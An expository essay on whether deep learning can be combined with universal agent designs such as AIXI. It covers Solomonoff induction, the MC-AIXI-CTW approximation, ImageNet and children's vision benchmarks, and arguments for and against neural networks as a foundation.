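# Combining deep learning with universal agent designs such as AIXI: whether it can be done and what it requires

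## What a universal agent is, and which parts cannot be computed

A universal agent is an agent defined to learn and act well in every environment of a very broad class, usually all those that a computer program could generate. The best-known design is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it gives every computable environment some probability, with more for the simpler ones. It revises those probabilities with experience, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is a definition rather than a program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which physicists understand well but which gives no recipe for a modern combustion engine.

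Deep learning developed with little help from this theory. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet identified objects in photographs far more accurately than older methods, researchers have trained increasingly large networks to find patterns in images, sound and text with a practical amount of computation. AIXI specifies what an ideal agent would compute, and trained networks are the obvious tool for computing something close to it. Whether the combination works depends on which parts of AIXI a network can approximate, so we need to examine those parts separately.

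### The cycle of action and percept

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the current action. The only constraint is that an action cannot change earlier percepts.

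This setting is much more general than that of most work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which usually assumes that the environment has a state, that the agent can see or infer it, and that the rules stay fixed. In this setting, the whole history serves as the state, and because the history only gets longer, no state occurs twice.

The agent aims to maximise the sum of its rewards up to some last cycle $m$. In Hutter's example, an agent plays chess and receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. If it maximised only the next reward, it would have no basis for choosing its moves for nearly the whole game.

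If the agent knew the true environment, which the literature calls $\mu$, it could find the best action using ordinary decision theory, and Hutter claims no novelty for that part. Because the agent does not know $\mu$, AIXI replaces it with a weighted average of all computable environments, using weights from an older theory of prediction.

### The Solomonoff prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing what generates it. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer, and feed it a program made of coin flips. The Solomonoff prior of a bit string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

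$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all minimal programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability of getting $p$ from $\ell(p)$ fair coin flips, so a 20-bit program has weight $2^{-20}$. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The sum includes this program, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$.

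Given data $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Suppose $x$ is a thousand bits of 010101… and some 20-bit program prints this pattern forever. A program that prints the pattern for a thousand bits and then breaks it must also encode where the break occurs. If that takes 15 more bits, the program's weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{15}$, about 33,000, so the predicted probability that the pattern continues is close to 1.

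We can measure how fast such a predictor learns by its total log loss, which is at most $K$ bits on a computable sequence, even over infinitely many predictions. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn, and this product never falls below $2^{-K}$. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns the product into the sum of the log losses, so that sum is at most $K$. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol a probability below one half, its log loss is more than one bit, so on a sequence with a 20-bit program this can happen at most 20 times.

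Noisy sources have a bound of the same kind. If the data come from any computable distribution $\mu$, then, as Hutter restates Solomonoff's result,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

The left side adds up the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities over all time. This sum can stay finite only if the gaps shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

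The choice of the universal machine $U$ remains open. Any universal machine can imitate another using a fixed translation program, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) uses this to show that the priors defined by two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor. The effect of this constant becomes negligible over a long enough sequence. With little data it may not be negligible, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of $U$ could matter in practice.

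### The Bayesian mixture

A sequence predictor only watches. For an agent the hypotheses have to be environments, which read actions and emit percepts, and the prior has to carry over to them. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the general form. Choose a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, give each environment $\nu$ in it a prior weight $w_\nu$, and average:

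$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule updates the weights. Each environment's weight is multiplied by the probability of that percept under the environment, then divided by the total over all environments so that the weights again sum to one. If the percept was impossible under an environment, that environment's weight drops to zero, which is why *AIXIjs* (2017), the write-up of a software demonstration of such agents, treats the procedure as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. In AIXI, the class contains every computable environment, and the initial weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

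Veness and colleagues prove a bound for any mixture of this kind. The expected squared prediction errors, summed over time, are at most

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{-\ln w_\nu + D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)\big\},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\nu$'s probabilities are from the true ones over the period in question. If the true environment is itself in the class, $D$ is zero for it, and with AIXI's weights the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe then costs at most 693 in total squared error over the agent's whole life, however long that is.

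The general version matters more to a builder because it covers the case where the class lacks the true environment but contains something close to it, which is the most a builder can hope for in practice. It also implies that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model.

### The choice of action

The average $\xi$ obeys all the rules for an environment, so an agent can plan in it as if it were the known truth. AIXI is the policy that is optimal in $\xi$, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it in just those words. Written out for an agent with last cycle $m$, the action at time $t$ is

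$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_t+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI's formula for choosing an action is easiest to read from right to left. A possible future is a list of further actions and percepts up to cycle $m$. Its weight is the sum of $2^{-\text{length}(q)}$ over every program $q$ that, given the agent's past actions and the actions in that future, prints the past percepts followed by the future ones. The formula multiplies this weight by the total reward in that future. It then works backwards from cycle $m$ to the present, and in each cycle it sums over the possible percepts for each action and keeps only the action with the highest total. The agent takes the action selected for the present cycle.

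The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can depend on what it sees. The innermost sum includes only deterministic programs, but it still covers noisy environments because, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

An example with two environments shows the arithmetic. Environment X has prior 0.8 and gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". Environment Y has prior 0.2 and gives 0 for "left" and 1 for "right". With no other information, the expected reward is 0.8 for "left" and 0.2 for "right", so the agent chooses "left". Now a lamp comes on before the agent chooses, which happens with probability 0.1 under X and 0.9 under Y. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the lamp coming on gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for X and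 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Y. Dividing each product by their total, 0.26, gives new weights of about 0.31 for X and 0.69 for Y. The expected reward is now about 0.31 for "left" and 0.69 for "right", so the agent chooses "right" instead.

The example also shows where exploration comes from. Suppose the agent can either choose at once or first spend a cycle checking the lamp. Choosing at once gives an expected reward of 0.8. If the agent checks, then with probability 0.18 the lamp is on and Y is true, so "right" earns the reward. With probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 the lamp is off and X is true, so "left" earns it. The expected reward after checking is therefore 0.90, and the agent should check if checking loses it less than 0.1 in reward. The agent explores without an added bonus for curiosity. The gain appears only if the plan includes the choice after the check, which will matter once computers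 have to do the planning.

### What "optimal" means here

AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. The same average, calculated for any agent, is the Legg–Hutter measure of that agent's intelligence. Genewein and colleagues stress that this does not make AIXI the best agent in each individual environment. Hutter shows why no agent could be, using two worlds in which the first action leads forever to either heaven, with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or hell, with a reward of 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one world, and action 1 does in the other. If an agent does not know which world it is in, whichever action it picks would lead to hell in one of them, and nothing it learns later could undo that.

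The average also depends on the weights more than the prediction results suggest. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI never comes to act optimally under some perverse but still universal priors. AIXI is also not computable, so it is not in its own class of hypotheses. A world that contains a second AIXI therefore fails the "grain of truth" condition, which requires the prior to give the true environment positive probability.

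### What it would cost to run

No computer can finish the inner sum over programs. A machine can start all programs in parallel, run them longer and longer, and add the weight of each one that prints the right percepts. The running total then climbs towards the true value, a property that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls "lower semicomputable". But the machine can never determine how close the total is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something, and no general procedure can decide whether it will. There is therefore no point at which the machine can safely compare two actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, the best action in the general case is uncomputable, not just hard to compute.

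Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, is computable because it considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. He shows that it is at least as good as any other agent within those limits. It relies on brute force, so its running time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. Even when $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, there are about $10^{30}$ programs to consider.

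Planning is a separate computational problem, which remains even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Computing the alternating sums and maxima requires considering every combination of action and percept at every step, so the work grows as the number of combinations raised to the number of steps. With 4 actions, 16 percepts and 10 steps, there are $64^{10}$ branches, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion branches per second would need about 36 years to make one decision.

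Sixteen possible percepts is also a very small number. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 bits, so it has $2^{4096}$ possible values, a number with 1,234 digits, and even a single step of exhaustive search is infeasible. Hutter had this kind of input in mind from the start. He describes an agent with a digital video camera, percepts and actions of about $2^{16}$ bits, and a life of about $2^{32}$ cycles. Such an agent practically never sees the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learned from similar images. Hutter notes that there is no obvious universal measure of similarity between histories. AIXI does not need one, because its programs find regularities of any form, but every substitute that a computer can run does.

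### MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version that ran

Veness and colleagues built the first direct, computable approximation of the AIXI formula, an agent called MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), or MC-AIXI-CTW for short. It predicts with context tree weighting, an algorithm for predicting sequences of bits, instead of AIXI's sum over programs. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all as AIXI does.

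In context tree weighting, each hypothesis is a small decision tree. The tree branches on the latest bit of the history, then perhaps on the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed this context so far. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a one with probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and no zeros give 0.875. Each tree has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of a code for its shape, so trees with shorter codes get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

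The number of trees explodes with the depth they may reach. There are 5 of depth two or less, 677 of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. The algorithm still computes the exact average over all of them, because the trees share branches. At each node $n$ it keeps a weighted probability

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P^{\text{counts}}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

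Half the weight goes to trees that stop at this node and use its counts, and half to trees that split again on the next older bit. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth, not the number of trees. To model an environment with this predictor, Veness and colleagues add the action's bits to the context without predicting them, and keep a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. If the environment follows unchanging rules that depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the average squared error per cycle over $n$ cycles falls at the rate of $\log n/n$.

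The planner grows a tree of imagined histories by repeated simulation. Each simulation starts from the present and descends. At a point where the agent moves, it takes the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average return so far (scaled to 0–1)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{visits to this history})}{\text{visits to this action}}},$$

so that actions which have done well get more visits and neglected ones get another try. At a point where the environment moves, the planner draws a percept at random from the context trees' prediction. When the simulation leaves the part of the tree that exists already, it adds a node and plays random actions up to the horizon. It then averages the reward it collected into every node on the way back. The planner can stop at any time and return the best action found. With unlimited simulations its estimates converge on those of the full search. In practice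 between 250 and 25,000 per decision were enough on the small tests.

There were nine of these tests. On eight of them the agent came close to optimal play on an ordinary workstation of the time:

| Test | Bits per observation | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 1 | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 4 | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
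| Tiger | 2 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 3 | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 1 | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 18 | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Some of the test problems are difficult despite being small. In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time but carries a penalty of 1, while opening that door carries a penalty of 100. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average reward against the opponent used is 1/18, or about 0.056, and the agent reached it only after five million cycles. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learners,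 U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every test where they could be compared.

Veness and colleagues also swapped their planner for a cruder one, which tries each first action many times and continues at random, without building a search tree. The average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 on the extended tiger problem, but by 0.05 or less on the other seven tests. They attributed the small drops to their modest choice of tests, in which an accurate model mattered more than long plans. That seems right, so the results are better evidence for the predictor than for the planner.

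The ninth test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. Each cycle, the agent received only 16 bits, which described the walls around it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

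Veness and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. No observation in their tests was longer than 18 bits, and a 64 by 64 image is more than 200 times as long. The deepest memory in the experiments, 96 bits before the current percept, would cover at most a row and a half of the previous picture. A bigger problem than depth is that a context tree reads bits strictly in order of recency and keeps separate counts for each context. Two pictures of the same cat that differ in one early pixel can therefore end up at different leaves, and what the agent has learned at one leaf is of no use at the other. Veness and colleagues suggest letting the tree branch on arbitrary yes-or-no functions of the history instead of the raw bits, but somebody has to supply those functions, and nobody knew how to write them by hand for images.

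The agent also lost AIXI's built-in exploration. It planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most information to become useful within the plan, so it explored by taking random actions, nearly always at first and less often over time.

### Deep networks and log loss

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer of units receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as setting negative values to zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces a probability for each thing that could come next. Training starts from random weights and uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually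 came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 0.5 and about 6.6 bits if it was 0.01. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. On average, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The total loss over a sequence is the same quantity that Solomonoff's bound limits to $K$ bits. Because every picture passes through the same weights, what the network learns from one cat can change its output for another, which the separate counts of a context tree do not allow.

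Genewein and colleagues think that training a very large network to minimise log loss on text from the whole internet can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction, and that the AIXI design would add explicit planning to it. They call the arguments for this incomplete and note that today's models are still weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

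### What a builder has to supply

AIXI's formula is short partly because it assumes unlimited computation. A real agent needs a predictor to replace the sum over programs. The predictor must give usable probabilities for the next percept under any action the agent considers, including actions it has never tried, for which the convergence bound gives no guarantee. It must also keep improving as the history grows. AIXI needs no representation, since it stores the whole history and reruns every program on it. A real agent must choose what to keep from millions of pixels, and that choice determines which situations it treats as alike.

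In AIXI's formula, the goal is defined by a reward that arrives with each percept, but in practice someone has to produce that reward. Hutter assumed that people would do it, as the part of the environment that dictates "what is good and what is wrong". The planner has to find good actions from a tiny sample of the possible futures, drawn from a model that is wrong in places. The designer can partly choose where prediction ends and planning begins. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a universal agent that predicts its own future return instead of the next percept, and so needs no model of the environment to plan with. AIXI explores without any added mechanism, but an agent with a short horizon needs one. MC-AIXI-CTW used random actions as a stopgap, which its designers did not expect to work well on harder problems.

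## Whether deep learning's perception is good enough to build on

Nobody could write by hand the visual features that MC-AIXI-CTW would have needed to learn from pictures. Deep networks find such features themselves when they train on enough examples, which suggests a simple argument for combining deep learning with universal agents. Since 2012, deep learning has made human-level pattern recognition routine. A general agent needs that kind of recognition, and the computable universal agents lacked it, so designs for general agents should include deep learning.

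*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in the early years of deep learning, already took the new results in vision and speech as proof that a simple architecture with a general learning algorithm is a path to general intelligence. It described AIXI as a formalisation of the same principles that is useless in practice.

### Özkural's postulates and the Google DeepMind version

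Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, developed the argument in more detail. He listed the conditions a system must meet to approximate Solomonoff's induction and AIXI and also be versatile in practice, then considered how far deep learning met them.

| Condition | What it demands | Deep learning in 2018, in Özkural's view |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The system can learn any computable model | Networks can approximate any continuous function, and some designs add an external memory |
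| Stochastic models | The models express uncertainty | Possible, and likely to make networks more robust |
| Bayesian prediction and a principle of induction | Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short programs | No explicit principle, though training resembles lossy compression |
| Practical approximation | A feasible algorithm instead of exponential search | Gradient descent is efficient but finds only a local optimum |
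| Incremental learning | New learning builds on old | Memory across tasks remains a problem |
| Modularity | Separate, reusable parts for different tasks | First steps |
| Cognitive architecture | An organisation that covers memory, reasoning, planning, language and movement | First steps, such as agents that imagine future states |

Özkural thought that deep learning could meet almost all of these conditions after major improvements. He wrote that experiments had not yet shown advantages of direct approximations of AIXI over deep learning. He concluded that it would be prudent to at least try integrating deep learning into existing AI architectures or building new ones entirely from networks.

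The claim in the completeness row is weaker than it looks, because the approximation theorem guarantees only that some large enough network matches a given continuous function on inputs of a fixed size, not that training will find that network. A network with a fixed number of layers also performs a fixed number of steps, whereas a program can loop for as long as the task requires.

Özkural also listed assumptions built into deep learning, and one matters for an agent that is supposed to be universal. Vision networks succeed partly because their design makes assumptions about images. Their early layers apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and later layers combine the results into larger patterns. AIXI's only assumption is that simpler environments are more likely. An agent that uses a vision network also inherits the network's assumptions, which will help it only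 in environments where they hold.

Genewein and colleagues use theory to arrive at a similar design, a large trained predictor with planning added. They combine a result showing that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does with another showing that training on log loss could in principle bring a large network close to the universal predictor. They leave open how much of the planning today's agent software already supplies, and whether networks fine-tuned with rewards learn to plan internally. In their version the network replaces the whole predictor, whereas in the simpler version of the argument it only recognises things for another predictor to use.

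### The ImageNet record

The usual evidence for human-level recognition comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 an annual competition used 1,000 of its categories and about 1.2 million of its pictures. Every group trained on the same pictures and was scored on the same unseen ones. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and it made an error if none of them was the right label. Random guessing would therefore fail 99.5% of the time. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the winning error rates:

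| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

After 2017 the organisers retired this part of the competition, because there was little left for it to measure.

The human error rate usually quoted for comparison is 5.1%. The textbook credits ResNet with being the first to beat it, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had already reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015. The 5.1% came from one person, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes. This annotator practised on other images and then labelled about 1,500 test images, using an interface that showed 13 example pictures for every category. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12.0%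 of 258 images wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8% of them wrong. The challenge's organisers also made an "optimistic" estimate from 204 images that both people had labelled, counting an image as correct if either person got it right. On those images, the human error was 2.4% and GoogLeNet's was 4.9%.

Human error on this test could be anywhere from 2.4% to 12%, depending on who took it and how much they had practised. The two main causes of human error were confusing similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, and not remembering that a category existed. Both depend more on knowing a list of 1,000 names than on seeing. The test did not measure whether a person or a program could count objects, follow a line or judge which of two things was nearer. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The network's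 average error also hid large differences between categories. For letter openers, one of the three worst categories, its error was 49%.

The networks trained on about 1,200 labelled pictures per category, whereas the annotator had 13 examples on the screen and a lifetime of visual experience.

Speech recognition advanced in the same years and soon reached ordinary products. *AIXIjs* lists it with image recognition among the breakthroughs of machine learning. According to *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), home assistants such as Alexa and Google Home used neural networks to turn sound into words, then much older rule-based methods to decide how to respond. These assistants were modest early examples of combining trained perception with a different kind of decision procedure, which is roughly what the integration argument proposes.

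### Pictures made to fool a network

Networks that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on pictures that a person would find easy. Özkural mentioned three such failures. A network can misclassify a picture after a small change, mistake an artificial image for a natural object it does not resemble, or change its answer when a specially designed patch is added to an unrelated picture. He thought these failures looked like overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples at the expense of new ones, and he did not know whether better networks would fix them.

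Finding such pictures requires little beyond the method used to train the network. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss, and the same calculation can show how each pixel affects it. Sublime describes DeepDream, a Google program that produces psychedelic images by exaggerating one of a network's outputs and adjusting the picture until it matches. An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the changes too small to notice.

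A single unit shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, then adds up the results. The values run from 0 to 1, and we change each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum moves by about 0.015. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they add up and the sum moves by 5.9, nearly 400 times as far. A real network is more complicated, but for very small changes to one picture it behaves much like such a sum.

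Random noise will rarely line up with the weights like this, so testing with random noise is a poor way to predict how a network will handle deliberate attacks. Whether attacks matter depends on the agent's environment, since an agent that reads web pages will probably encounter them but a warehouse robot may not.

### Tests of elementary vision

Most of the recent systems that process images are multimodal language models, which also take in text. Two benchmarks from January 2026 compare these models with people on tasks that need very little language or knowledge.

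Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 questions of 22 types, starting from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Two experts had to agree on every answer. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three attempts, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 had 14.2%. The gap varied a lot from one type of question to another:

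| Task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the same figure | 80% | 26.5% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30.0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 31.6% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four answers, and all the children came from one school, so the ranking by age is rough, whereas the comparison with adults uses far more data.

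The second benchmark, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result to the first. It uses ten kinds of task to test six abilities, including tracking, visual memory and completing partly hidden shapes. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32, while GPT-5 scored 67.33. Larger models were not reliably better on *KidVis*. Chen and colleagues found a small benefit from size. Within the Qwen3-VL family, a model with 4 billion weights scored 14.6%, one with 8 billion scored 13.1% and one with 235 billion scored 22.2%.

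Models that can answer university-level questions about diagrams get lost in a children's maze. Chen and colleagues think this is because the models turn the picture into something like a description in words, which loses exact shapes. In one question, three lines lead from three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, went wrong where the lines crossed, and swapped two of the bins.

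The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which image generators answer by drawing on the picture, which requires no description. The best generator solved 18.3% of the questions, and all three tested failed every maze. Drawing the answers did not solve the problem, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the models were different and the questions were partly different.

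High scores on other visual benchmarks can mislead because models can sometimes answer the questions without seeing the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures. A builder who chose a perception component by its MMMU score would therefore be judging it on an unknown mix of general knowledge and visual ability.

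The models in both benchmarks date from 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores don't show a fixed limit. Even models of the same generation differed a good deal, with Gemini leading the next-best model on BabyVision by 15 points. But as a general claim about perception, the first premise was false of the best models at the end of 2025. A narrower claim is well supported: trained networks match people at naming objects and similar tasks when they have plenty of labelled examples and new inputs resemble those examples.

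### Where perception sits in AIXI

AIXI has no separate component for recognition, although the second premise treats recognition as a component that a universal agent either has or lacks. Each of AIXI's hypotheses covers how the world changes and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, how the state of the world appears to the agent, so recognising a pattern is part of predicting with a good hypothesis.

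Suppose a camera with 64 by 64 black-and-white pixels records a ball rolling past for 100 frames. The frames contain 409,600 bits, so a program that lists them has a weight of about $2^{-409{,}600}$. Another program stores the ball's starting position and speed and draws a disc in the right place in each frame. If this program takes 5,000 bits, its weight is $2^{-5{,}000}$, so AIXI gives it vastly more weight than the list. It also predicts where the disc will be in frame 101. One of its variables holds the ball's position, and in that sense AIXI has recognised the ball, though it never produces a label for it.

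An image classifier is a different kind of thing. It computes the probability of a label given a picture, and the agent needs the probability of the next percept given its history and an action. Bayes' rule shows what the classifier leaves out:

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{picture})=\frac{P(\text{picture}\mid\text{label})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{picture})}$$

The network learns the left-hand side directly, so it never has to learn $P(\text{picture})$, which would be low for a strange picture. Its output probabilities also have to add up to one over its 1,000 labels, so it spreads all its probability over them even when the picture belongs to none of those categories. A label is also a very short summary, since one choice out of 1,000 carries at most 10 bits and a 224 by 224 colour picture contains 1.2 million.

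The premise holds if we reword it to say that computable universal agents lacked a predictor that could generalize from one percept to similar ones. A neural network can help in two ways. It can act as a front end, turning each picture into a few labels or yes-or-no features that a simpler predictor, such as a context tree, then learns to predict. Or it can be the predictor itself, as Genewein and colleagues propose, which is closer to AIXI.

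A front end is easier to build, but its mistakes become part of what the agent observes. The agent can allow for them if it knows how they arise. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a box or a bin, and the network labels it correctly 90% of the time. One look gives odds of 9 to 1 that the label is right. Three looks that agree give odds of $9^3$, or 729 to 1, if the errors are independent. But a network may well make the same mistake every time it sees the same object. Three looks then provide no more evidence than one, and an agent that assumes independence will be far too confident. Later stages also can't recover details that the front end has discarded.

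### Does the agent need a universal design?

Even if networks can supply what universal agents lacked, combining the two may not be the best approach. One alternative is to train a network end to end, from raw input to action, and let it learn whatever perception, prediction and planning it needs. *AIXIjs* reports that by 2016, networks trained to estimate the future reward of each action had reached human level at numerous Atari video games. By contrast, the universal agents in *AIXIjs* were searching for a reward dispenser in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. Genewein and colleagues admit that someone may build superintelligence before the theory and the practice are united.

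Defenders of the theory answer that these successes do not tell us what a general agent should do. *AIXIjs* calls them engineering successes rather than scientific ones, since the main ideas date from the early 1990s, and notes that a network trained to recognise cats cannot play chess. The chess objection is much weaker now that a single model can take in pictures, text and games. The point about engineering holds up better, because high scores do not tell a builder what to expect in an environment unlike those in training. Sublime gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players, but its first version could play only one of the game's three races, and only on the maps it knew, whereas human players of very modest skill have no trouble with a new map.

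Some of deep learning's best-known successes also relied on explicit planning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, with networks that estimated which moves to consider and who was winning. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in practically every non-toy problem, including chess, and that progress has come from making search more selective. This supports combining a network with a planner, which can be done without the rest of AIXI.

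Much depends on whether training can produce by itself what AIXI's formula spells out, and there is some evidence that it can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model worked out compact symbolic models of unfamiliar game-like environments and planned with them. I think supporters of end-to-end training are right that nobody had to build AIXI's structure in, and supporters of the theory are right that it prescribes planning with a compact model. The original argument's conclusion therefore seems too strong, because nobody has shown that a general agent must have an explicit universal design, though it may benefit from one.

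### Are networks a poor basis?

Sublime argues that neural networks are a poor foundation for general intelligence because of how they connect to the world and how they learn. He concludes that adding them to a general design would bring their limits into it.

Sublime starts with the input and output layers, which have a fixed format. He claims that changing the format, or any other part of the architecture, means training again from scratch. AIXI has a fixed format too, because its designer chooses the sets of possible percepts and actions in advance, yet it is still universal. The amount of information that can pass through the interface matters more, and a channel that carries text or video can carry a great deal. The claim about retraining is too strong. Sublime himself describes how engineers train an encoder, a network that compresses its input into useful features, and then insert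 it into a larger network. Özkural had already noted designs that add layers as needed.

Sublime also objects that gradient descent needs an objective whose slope it can calculate, and that many tasks have none. His own example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, suggests a way round this. The result of a game has no slope, but the program could still train its network to predict the winner, using gradient descent to reduce the prediction loss.

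He also holds that networks cannot learn symbolically, with explicit rules and structured data. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down the mechanics of its environments as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for them, which counts against his claim. This does not show that a network will always obey a rule it is given. A separate component is a safer way to enforce rules, which is a reason to combine networks with other methods.

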